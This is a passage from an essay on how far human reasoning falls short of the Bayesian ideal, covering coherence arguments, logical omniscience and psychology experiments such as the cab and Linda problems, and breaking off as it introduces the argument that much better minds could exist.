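# What the gap between human reasoning and the Bayesian ideal shows about the limits of minds

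## What is the Bayesian ideal, and what does falling short of it mean?

The Bayesian ideal is an imaginary reasoner who assigns a probability to every claim, keeps those probabilities consistent with one another, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, without using any time or computation. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Philosophers and statisticians use the ideal as a standard of good reasoning, and psychologists have compared people with it for more than half a century. People fall short of it, but the implications are much less clear. The shortfall might show that far better minds than human ones are possible, or that every finite mind must fall short in a similar way, or it might show nothing about minds in general.

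### Credences and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability: none is negative, the credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. A reasoner's prior is the set of credences they hold before getting the evidence in question.

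The rule for taking in evidence has two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out in detail. Drop to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Ratios survive this: a reasoner who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another stays twice as confident. Bayes' theorem gives the result for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

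P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The psychologist Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, applies this to breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of women in a region have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it. Before the test, a woman has a probability of 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of having cancer and testing positive, and 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891 of not having cancer and testing positive. A positive result rules out every other possibility, so rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives her a 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9.2%, chance of having cancer. The calculation is easier with whole people. Of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 without it, so about 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer.

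The positive test is quite good evidence, since it multiplies the odds of cancer by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99. Cancer remains improbable because it was so improbable before the test. Even the ideal reasoner, who arrives at a probability of 9.2%, does not know whether this woman has cancer. Some uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that it remains however well anyone uses the available evidence, and facing it does not mean that someone has reasoned badly.

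### Why coherence counts as an ideal

The oldest argument for coherence starts from betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and people still disagree about what he meant to prove. Suppose a person's credence in a claim fixes the price they will pay for a bet on it. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so they spend $105 to get $100 back. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a person is open to one if and only if their credences are incoherent.

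This argument is open to two objections. A confident person who hates gambling may rightly refuse a cheap bet, so what someone will pay for a bet can differ from what their credence implies. The threat of losing money also seems the wrong sort of reason to reject credences, because it shows that they are expensive without explaining what is wrong with them as beliefs.

The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James Joyce put forward in 1998, doesn't involve money. We can score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the scores, so that a lower total is better. The person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 scores 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Somebody with credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, scores 0.15125 and 1.05125. The incoherent person is further from the truth either way, and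 can work this out without learning whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a general theorem, which applies to any continuous measure of accuracy on which every coherent set of credences has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. On any such measure, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that is more accurate however the world turns out, and no coherent set has any such rival.

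The example also illustrates an objection raised by the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose the person knows that the chance of the claim being true is exactly 0.75. On the squared measure, every pair of credences that scores better than theirs whether the claim is true or false gives the claim a credence other than 0.75. It is therefore unclear why they should switch to credences that fit the evidence worse. The natural repair, 0.75 and 0.25, is coherent and matches the known chance, but it scores worse than the original pair if the claim is false. The theorem shows that something is wrong with incoherent credences without determining which credences should replace them.

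Credences also guide action, where the standard is to maximise expected utility. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by your credence in that outcome, adding up the products, and choosing the action with the highest total. If a follow-up examination has a value of 19 units for a woman who has cancer and −1 unit for a healthy woman, it is worth having whenever the credence in cancer exceeds 1 in 20. The woman should therefore have it if the credence is 9.2% but not if it is 1%, so an error in the credence can lead to the wrong choice.

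### What the ideal takes for granted

These arguments leave out the time and effort that reasoning takes. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, since a logical truth holds in every possibility and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1. A coherent reasoner also can't be less confident in a consequence than in the claim that entails it. So the ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of everything it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

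Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine the logical status of the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. It is a logical truth, but the student needs four rows to find that out, and it seems perfectly sensible for them to be unsure until the last row is done. The number of rows doubles with each additional variable, so a table for 300 variables would have more rows than the observable universe has atoms.

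Scientists are in the student's position too. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity entailed a known anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, and he became more confident in the theory. The astronomical data were at least fifty years old. He had learned only that his theory entailed the anomaly, which an ideal reasoner would have known as soon as it considered the theory.

Pettigrew, building on Ian Hacking's 1967 work, thinks it is unfair to hold people to this standard. Both the betting argument and the accuracy argument compare options across all possible worlds. He holds that the comparison should instead cover every world that the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. The student with a half-finished table has not ruled out worlds where the formula is false, so being uncertain about it is not a fault. Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of agents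 with unlimited computation and storage. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects even that, arguing that the requirement is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational".

Much of this dispute is about whom to call irrational, and we can compare minds without settling it. A reasoner that could do unlimited computation without using time or energy would do at least as well on average, judged by its own prior, as any limited reasoner with the same prior and evidence. This ideal reasoner therefore sets an upper limit, whether or not anyone ought to resemble it. *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel 2017) extends the Bayesian models to imperfect agents and finds that forming new credences by the ideal's rules does not always give them the best results. The best way for a brain to reason may therefore be rather unlike the ideal.

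### Coherence is not ability

So far falling short has meant incoherence. A reasoner can also make poor use of evidence, and can do this with perfectly coherent credences.

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent could watch it land heads 100 times in a row and still have a credence of exactly one half in heads on the next toss. No bookmaker could build a Dutch book against them. A second person starts out with a credence of one in a million that the coin has two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. After 20 heads in a row, this person gives the two hypotheses roughly even odds, and after 30 they favour the two-headed coin by about a thousand to one. Both people follow Bayes' theorem exactly, but they start with different priors. Updating only rescales credences, so the first person's zero credence in a two-headed coin stays at zero however many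 heads they see.

A seemingly open-minded prior can also prevent learning. Someone who claims to know nothing about the coin might spread credence evenly over every possible sequence of 101 tosses. After 100 heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are equally probable, so this person has learned no more than the dogmatist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Rudolf Carnap with the general point that some coherent priors give every contingent possibility a credence above zero and still never generalise from data.

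Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior good. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be even-handed, which is hard to state because what counts as even-handed depends on the scale one chooses. If a square's side is somewhere between 1 and 4 centimetres, spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a credence of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres. Spreading it evenly over the possible areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives the same claim a credence of 3/15, or 1/5. A more ambitious proposal, Solomonoff induction, covers all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more prior weight, but no machine can compute it exactly.

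Evidence eases the problem up to a point. Under certain conditions, two coherent reasoners who share more and more evidence must be certain that their credences will converge in the long run. But convergence may take too long to help anybody, and the prior matters most when data are scarce. The Bayesian ideal is a family of reasoners, one for each coherent prior, so measuring how far a person falls short requires choosing one of them as the standard. The screening problem includes a prior, but most problems outside textbooks do not.

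### Four levels of performance

For any kind of task, one can distinguish four levels of performance:

1. Actual people, with the habits and training that they have.
2. The best program that a human brain could run. "Program" here covers any method, habit or notation that a brain can use.
3. The best physical machine, whatever its materials and its program.
4. The Bayesian ideal.

We can call the distance between actual people and the best program for a human brain the design gap. The hardware gap is the distance between that program and the best physical machine, and the universal gap is the distance between that machine and the Bayesian ideal. The last gap is universal because every reasoner made of matter is subject to it. The best program for a human brain is an example of what computer scientists have studied as bounded optimality, which means running the program that does best on a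 given machine in a given environment.

Gigerenzer's screening problem gives a nearly pure case of the design gap. He put the question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them believed that the chance of cancer after a positive result was between 80% and 90%, and another 19% believed that it was 1%. After one session on turning the percentages into counts of people, 87% could work out the answer. The doctors had the same brains as before and a better method. (A computer program, as he points out, does equally well with either format.)

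Chess has all three gaps. Most players would improve with better training, and chess programs beat every human champion. No machine has yet worked out how a perfectly played game ends, though a logically omniscient reasoner would know this from the rules alone. The world champion may be well below the best that a brain could do, and today's strongest program may be well below the best possible machine. Champions and programs therefore give only minimum values for the two middle levels, which nobody has measured.

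The sizes of the gaps have no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, the measure of performance and the machine's computational limits. Changing the measure, for example, can reverse the ranking of two doctors even when their beliefs stay the same. In the screening problem, the ideal answer has an expected squared error of about 0.083, all of it from irreducible uncertainty. A doctor who says 85% has an expected error of 0.658, while one who ignores the test result and says 1% has an expected error of 0.090, almost as good as the ideal. But if the measure is whether they order a follow-up examination that is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 5%, the doctor who says 85% does better. That doctor orders the examination, as the ideal reasoner would, while the doctor who says 1% sends the woman home without it.

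The budget matters just as much. "The best physical machine" is undefined until we specify how much matter, energy and time the machine may use. A larger budget widens the hardware gap and narrows the universal gap by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. The lower boundary similarly depends on whether the brain may use pencil and paper, and for how long.

The comparison also has to hold the evidence constant, or a worse reasoner could do better just by having more information. This is usually easy, but the philosopher Daoust points out that it is sometimes impossible, because a person can have evidence that their ideal counterpart could not have. Evidence that one has just made a mistake in a calculation seems to be an example.

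With the tasks, measure, budget, prior and evidence in place, the arithmetic is simple:

shortfall of actual people = design gap + hardware gap + universal gap

An experiment that compares people's answers with Bayes' theorem measures the total shortfall, while claims about minds in general concern one of the three gaps that add up to it. The claim that much better reasoners than any human could exist is about the hardware gap. The claim that every finite mind must fall short is about the universal gap, and the claim that people could reason far better with the brains they have is about the design gap. A total shortfall of ten points could come entirely from any one of the three, so the total by itself supports none of these claims.

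Psychologists can usually mark an answer wrong only when somebody has computed the right one. On such tasks a physical machine, such as the experimenter's calculator, has already reached the ideal, so the universal gap is close to zero. The universal gap could still contribute to people's errors on these tasks. Most of the problems that brains deal with may be far too large for exact calculation, and a brain with rough methods suited to those problems could well apply them to a small laboratory problem that would have been easy to calculate exactly.

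## How far do people fall short, and how much of the gap is real?

In the 1960s psychologists began comparing people's judgments with Bayes' theorem on problems simple enough to have a definite answer. Many of these problems used bags of coloured chips. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

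Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the other four red chips raise the odds from even to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a credence of 97%, but people typically say 70% to 80%.

### Revising too little and revising too much

*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013, reprinting work from 1968) calls this pattern conservatism. People's opinions move in the right direction, and usually in proportion to what Bayes' theorem requires, but they don't move far enough. Edwards wrote that, as a first approximation, people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. The bag example fits this estimate. Someone who says 70% has treated a surplus of four red chips as a surplus of one, and someone who says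 80% has treated it as a surplus of about 1.6.

Edwards thought that people understand what a single chip is worth but are bad at combining several. Some of his own data don't quite fit this view. In three experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism stayed constant as the amount of data grew, although one might expect people to combine data less well when there is more of it. People were also less conservative when each piece of data was weaker evidence.

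Perhaps the participants didn't trust the experimenter. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, point out that the draws in the classic experiments were often not random, because the experimenter could tell the chips apart by touch and produce whichever colour the plan called for. A participant who suspects this should treat each chip as an unreliable report of a random draw, which by Bayes' theorem means revising less. If they think that three reports in ten give the wrong colour, a red chip has a probability of 0.58 if the bag is the mostly red one and 0.42 if it is the other, and the same 12 chips justify a credence of only 78%. Distrust could therefore account for the whole error in this example, but only if participants distrusted the experimenter quite a lot.

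Doubt about the source of evidence can't explain why people sometimes revise their beliefs too much, because it only ever makes the evidence weaker. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people know in which direction to revise but not exactly how far. If so, revisions should vary too little with the strength of the evidence, making them too large when it is weak and too small when it is strong. The paper reports this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. The markets involved no experimenter whom people might distrust. The pattern also helps explain the earlier finding that conservatism shrinks as the evidence gets weaker.

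How people react to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer an underlying state, such as which bag this is, or to forecast a future outcome, such as the colour of the next chip. People reacted too little when inferring and too much when forecasting. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, trace such reversals to limited attention and imprecise processing, and their model predicts overreaction in complex environments. People misjudge how much weight evidence deserves, but the direction of the mistake depends on the situation, so they are not conservative by nature.

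### The cab problem

Conservative reasoners give new evidence too little weight and so stay too close to their priors. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman became famous for experiments in which people seemed to ignore their priors.

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a problem that the two had introduced in 1972. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs belong to the Green company and 15% to the Blue company. A witness says the cab was Blue, and the court finds that in the same conditions the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds on Blue are 15 to 85, and the testimony multiplies them by 80/20, which gives 12 to 17, or a 41% probability that the cab was Blue. The median answer, also the most common, is 80%.

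An answer of 80% is correct for anyone who starts out thinking that the two companies are equally likely to be responsible, and nobody told the participants that Green and Blue cabs have accidents at the same rate. But when Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out of the story, almost everyone answered 15%. People evidently accept the proportion of cabs as their prior when they have nothing else to go on, and ignore it once there is a witness. They can also rely too heavily on that proportion. When another group was asked how likely the witness was to report a Blue cab, the typical answer was 15%, as if the witness never made mistakes. The right answer is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 29%.

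People don't always neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population. In another version of the cab problem, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, and the median answer fell to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman think this is because the new base rate suggests a cause (Green drivers are reckless), while the proportion of cabs in a city doesn't. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel kept the original base rate but replaced the witness with a clue about whether the cab had an intercom. This clue was equally strong evidence but pointed less directly at one particular cab, and the median answer was 48%. All three versions require the same calculation, but the median error was 39 percentage points in the original, 19 in the second and 7 in Bar-Hillel's.

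Expertise does not remove the error. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys put a similar question to 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if it affects one person in 1,000 and the test gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Almost half said 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer of about 2%. The question omits how often the test detects the disease when it is present, but this cannot justify an answer of 95%, because the probability is only about 2% even if the test never misses a case, and lower if it does.

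### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

The cab problem becomes much easier if we imagine 100 cabs. The witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so 12 of the 29 cabs called Blue really are Blue. Counts like these, which keep the base rate, are called natural frequencies. The gynaecologists learned to use them in the training session that Gigerenzer described.

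Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made the case for natural frequencies in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They gave people a series of problems using either percentages or natural frequencies. Without any instruction, participants got far more answers right with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that percentages are a recent invention, but humans and other animals have always learned how often things happen by observing one case at a time. On their view, the earlier experiments mostly showed that people reason badly with an unfamiliar notation.

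Other researchers have confirmed the effect many times. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, tried to reconcile twenty years of this work in a meta-analysis, which they published in full in 2017. The improvement is real, but most people still get the problems wrong. In a paper collected in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), Weber, Binder and colleagues ask why only 24% of people can solve these problems even in natural frequencies.

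One answer is that natural frequencies make the structure of the problem visible but leave the reasoning to the reader. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer distinguish two accounts in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*. In the first, evolution gave people an automatic ability to use natural frequencies. In the second, the counts show which groups lie inside others (the sick people who test positive are some of the people who test positive), and the reader still has to reason deliberately from there. They found that differences in how people process information predict who gets the answer right. This favours the second account, since an automatic ability shouldn't depend much on how analytically someone thinks. The format also mainly benefits people who are already good with numbers.

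The format effect shows that the size of people's errors with percentages is a bad guide to what a human brain can do. It is often treated as evidence that the original errors were artefacts, which is only partly right. Percentages and counts carry the same information about the case, so a Bayesian reasoner would reach the same credence from either. Someone whose answer changes with the notation therefore falls short of the ideal, even if all their answers in one notation are correct.

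### Linda

Unlike the cab problem, the conjunction rule requires no multiplication. It says that two statements cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone, since whenever both are true, each is true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule, using a description of a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she studied philosophy, cared a lot about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. People were asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

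Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that they called representativeness. In their account, people judge how well Linda matches the stereotype of each group and report the answer as a probability. When other participants ranked eight such statements by how well Linda fitted them, their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the average ranking by probability.

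An obvious objection is that people given a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and active feminist" naturally assume that the plain "bank teller" isn't a feminist, because otherwise the question would be silly. On that reading, choosing the second option breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this objection and tried a series of variations, in what they called increasingly desperate attempts to get people to obey the rule.

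| Version of the Linda question | Participants | Preferred the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick one to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
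| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with training in statistics | 36% |

Spelling out that the bank teller may or may not be a feminist cuts the error rate from 82% to 57%, so many of the original participants may have been answering a different question. Even with the clearer wording, though, more than half of participants got it wrong.

A better test of the objection is to split the statements between two groups, so that no participant sees both. Someone who sees only "bank teller" in a list of unrelated jobs and hobbies has no reason to add "and not a feminist". Across 86 untrained participants, the feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, averaging 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, also quotes the reply that most bank tellers, even former protesters, probably aren't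 active feminists, which would make the popular answer wrong on either reading. This reply is weaker because it depends on a guess about bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in doctors. They asked 103 internists to rank the likelihood of symptoms in cases such as a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Across these cases, an average of 91% thought the patient was more likely to have a typical symptom together with an unusual one (shortness of breath and partial paralysis, say) than to have the unusual one. When asked directly, 60 out of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one among possibly several, so the error did not come from reading "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else".

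Another defence is that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which is a legitimate meaning of the word. One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments doesn't use the word. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. Participants choose a sequence and win $25 if it turns up anywhere in the rolls. Two of the options are red-green-red-red-red and green-red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't win unless the shorter one wins too, but it looks more like the output of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. This result seems to me the hardest to explain away, because the task involves no stereotype, no ambiguous connective and no mention of probability.

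Still, the error is easier to reduce than its fame suggests. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the Linda experiment with small payments and got significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. They report an even larger drop when people could consult one another, especially when the group grew from two to three. They doubt that such errors matter much to real economic decisions. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves noticed that much of the effect also disappears when people are asked how many people out of 100 fit each description, instead of how probable each description is.

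### Confidence

All these problems include the numbers needed to work out the right answer. Most beliefs don't come with such numbers, but we can still check how often someone is right when they say they are 80% sure. A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give a credence of 0.8 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other credence. Calibration doesn't require knowledge, since someone who guesses on every question with two possible answers and says they are 50% sure each time will be perfectly calibrated, even though their answers are useless.

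People are often overconfident in their answers to general knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people choose an answer and then look for reasons to support it. They asked participants to list reasons for and against each of two answers before choosing one, and this markedly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. In a second experiment, only listing reasons against the chosen answer helped.

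As with Linda, part of the overconfidence depends on what the experimenters chose to ask. Quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers, and a sensible rule of thumb fails more often on those than it does in everyday life. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people to compare the populations of cities drawn at random from a list, and the overconfidence disappeared. But it tends to return when the questions are hard, however they are selected.

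People are too cautious with chips and too confident about facts, and Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) how one cause can produce both findings. Suppose someone's credence is correctly 90% for each of many claims, but they report it with random slips of up to ten points either way. Only 90% of the claims they report at 100% are true, so they look overconfident. If the correct answer to a problem is instead 97%, a slip can raise the report by at most three points but lower it by much more, so the average report is below 97% and the person looks conservative. Some part of both errors may therefore be noise, as we would expect if people judge from a few cases they happen to remember or imagine. Noise is a real shortfall, but a different one from having a systematically wrong rule.

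### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments can't show people's underlying competence in reasoning to be faulty. He thought the rules of good reasoning have to be justified by ordinary people's considered intuitions, much as a grammar of English is justified by what English speakers find acceptable. English speakers make slips of the tongue, but it makes little sense to say that they are all wrong about English. Cohen thought the same was true of reasoning, because people's competence is the source of the standard. Mistakes in experiments must therefore have other causes, such as a misleading presentation, a lack of mathematical education, or an experimenter who has applied the wrong rule.

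There are two problems with this. The arguments for coherence in terms of betting losses and accuracy don't simply report what people find intuitive, so the standard has other support. And considered intuitions often side with the experimenters. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of 24 physicians their own errors, the physicians did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. (The evidence here isn't all on one side. Of 58 students who read one argument for each answer to the Linda problem, 65% found the fallacious one more convincing.)

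In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to settle the matter with data. They reasoned that if errors were only momentary slips, errors on one task shouldn't predict errors on another. They found that performance was correlated across many tasks, and that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability gave the textbook answer more often. They took the second finding as some evidence that the textbook answer is right, because they thought people who understand a problem better are more likely to reach the correct answer.

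This argument is fairly persuasive for the Linda problem, where the effect of statistical training supports the same conclusion. It is less persuasive as a general method, because people who do well on academic tests may simply have learned the conventions that academics use to mark reasoning problems. On problems like the cab problem, Stanovich and West did not find that more able participants were more likely to give the Bayesian answer, so the result of their own test is unclear there.

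The dispute matters less for comparing minds than it might appear to. Even if Cohen is right that nobody in these experiments deserves to be called irrational, the participants who bet on the longer sequence of dice rolls had a worse chance of winning than they could have had, and the 11 people at Harvard who answered 2% had a better idea of the patient's condition than the others. These differences in performance also show that human brains can do what most people in the experiments didn't do.

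### Where people come close to the ideal

Other researchers have looked for tasks on which people do well. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man will live, given his current age, or how much a film will earn in total, given what it has earned so far.

The ideal prediction depends on the prior. Suppose something will last for, or amount to, a total T, and we come across it when it has reached t. If we are equally likely to come across it at any point, the probability of finding it at t is proportional to 1/T for every total of at least t. We multiply the prior for T by 1/T, discard all totals below t, and predict the median of what is left. Human life spans cluster around an average, so the prediction for a child or a man of 40 should be close to that average, and it should rise noticeably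 only for an old man. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts, so their earnings roughly follow a power law, with a prior proportional to 1/T^γ for some constant γ. Once a film has earned t, the chance that its total will exceed some larger amount x is (t/x)^γ, and the median prediction is t × 2^(1/γ). If γ is 1.5, we should multiply whatever the film has earned so far by about 1.6.

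So no single rule of thumb is right for both questions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real data on each quantity and calculated the ideal predictions. For most quantities, the median human prediction was close to the ideal one, and people's predictions followed curves of the right shape. People did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, where their guesses followed the right kind of curve but were too long, presumably because they don't know much about pharaohs.

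These results are medians, however, and Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out in 2008 that a group could match the ideal even if each member knew only a few examples of films or life spans, because their errors would cancel out. The experiment shows that people's guesses together reflect the right distribution, but not how much of that distribution any one person knows.

Perception offers evidence about individuals. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, in *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (2002), had people judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. Each sense gives a noisy estimate. If the noise in the two is independent, the best combination is a weighted average in which each estimate's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

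weight on sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

If touch has twice the standard deviation of sight, its variance is four times as large, so sight should get 80% of the weight and touch 20%. The combined estimate then has 80% of the variance of sight alone. Ernst and Banks measured how noisy each sense was by itself and used this weighting rule to predict what people would do with both. When they added visual noise, people, without realizing they were doing statistics, shifted their reliance towards touch by about as much as predicted.

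People can do this and still fail the cab problem because an ability to learn from experience need not carry over to word problems. They learn about heights and life spans from long experience, whereas the cab problem gives them two percentages in a paragraph. In the perceptual case, "optimal" means only that people make the best use of the information their eyes and fingers deliver. The formula takes the noise in each sense as given, so it doesn't measure how much information the eyes and fingers lost.

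### Ideal-observer efficiency

To count that loss, vision scientists compare a person with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of everything in the stimulus itself. They then define

efficiency = evidence that the ideal observer needs / evidence that the person needs

where both have to reach the same level of performance. In a typical experiment a faint pattern appears on a screen among random visual noise, and the evidence is the energy of the pattern, which goes up with the square of its contrast. A person who needs ten times as much energy as the ideal observer to be right equally often has an efficiency of 10%. The measure is useful because it separates the difficulty of a task from the limitations of the person. If the noise makes a pattern hard for the ideal observer as well, that part of the difficulty is irreducible uncertainty and cancels out.

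Efficiency varies enormously between tasks. People can be remarkably efficient when they know exactly what simple pattern to look for and where it will be, as in experiments by Arthur Burgess and colleagues in 1981. They are less efficient at reading. Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore reported in *The Remarkable Inefficiency of Word Recognition* (2003) that efficiency in identifying words is inversely proportional to word length, so it is a fifth as high for a ten-letter word as for a two-letter one. An ideal observer compares the whole image with every possible word, and so can combine faint evidence from all the letters. Human readers need each letter to be separately identifiable, and can't read the word if the letters are too faint for that. A longer word contains more evidence overall, but they can't pool it.

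The gap remains even when readers know that the word must be one of a few very common ones. Lack of practice can hardly explain it, since adults have been reading for most of their lives. The format isn't unnatural either, because people designed writing to be easy to read. The gap therefore also exists outside contrived word problems.

We can put the results from the bags of chips on the same scale. If people need two to five observations to revise their credence as much as one observation warrants, their efficiency at arriving at a credence is 20% to 50%. But if the experimenter only asks them to name the more likely bag, anyone who goes with the more common colour will be right exactly as often as the ideal reasoner. The same person, seeing the same chips, then has an efficiency of 100%.

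In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected evidence that people fall short of optimal perception in many simple tasks. When one answer is more often correct, or pays better, people favour it less than they should, which looks a lot like Edwards's conservatism. They also misjudge how reliable their own perceptions are. Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop arguing about whether perception is optimal and instead build models of what people get wrong, which might be the noise, the prior, the costs of errors or the rule for choosing a response.

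Several scientists who commented on the review defended the search for optimal behaviour. They argued that the ideal helps identify which of these components has gone wrong, and that behaviour can look suboptimal because the experimenter has misunderstood the participant's goals or beliefs about the task. The second argument is the same as Cohen's objection, and the distrusted chips are an example of it. The argument is a fair warning about any single experiment, but it is too easy as a general defence of optimality, since almost any behaviour is optimal for somebody with the right combination of odd beliefs and goals.

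### What survives

Part of the gap originally reported isn't real. Some people who chose the feminist bank teller had interpreted the question in a different but sensible way, some who were cautious about the chips may have had good reason to be, and some overconfidence came from the selection of trick questions. But the students who bet real money on the longer sequence hadn't misread anything, three quarters of people fail Bayesian problems even in the format that suits them best, and nobody disputes that readers fail to use most of the evidence in a long, faint word.

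No single number describes the size of this gap. In one paper, the share of people who make the conjunction error on the Linda problem ranges from 90%, in a group that ranked eight statements, to 36%. People can also be close to ideal when combining sight with touch and far from it when combining letters. Averaging the published experiments wouldn't help much. Tversky and Kahneman chose problems they expected people to get wrong, since errors reveal which shortcuts people use, while Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose quantities people know from everyday life. An average for human reasoning as a whole would need a representative sample of the judgements people actually have to make, and researchers in neither tradition set out to collect one.

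## Does the gap show that much better reasoners are possible?

People fall well short of the Bayesian ideal on some tasks, and some writers conclude from this that minds far better than ours could exist. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an explicit moral.

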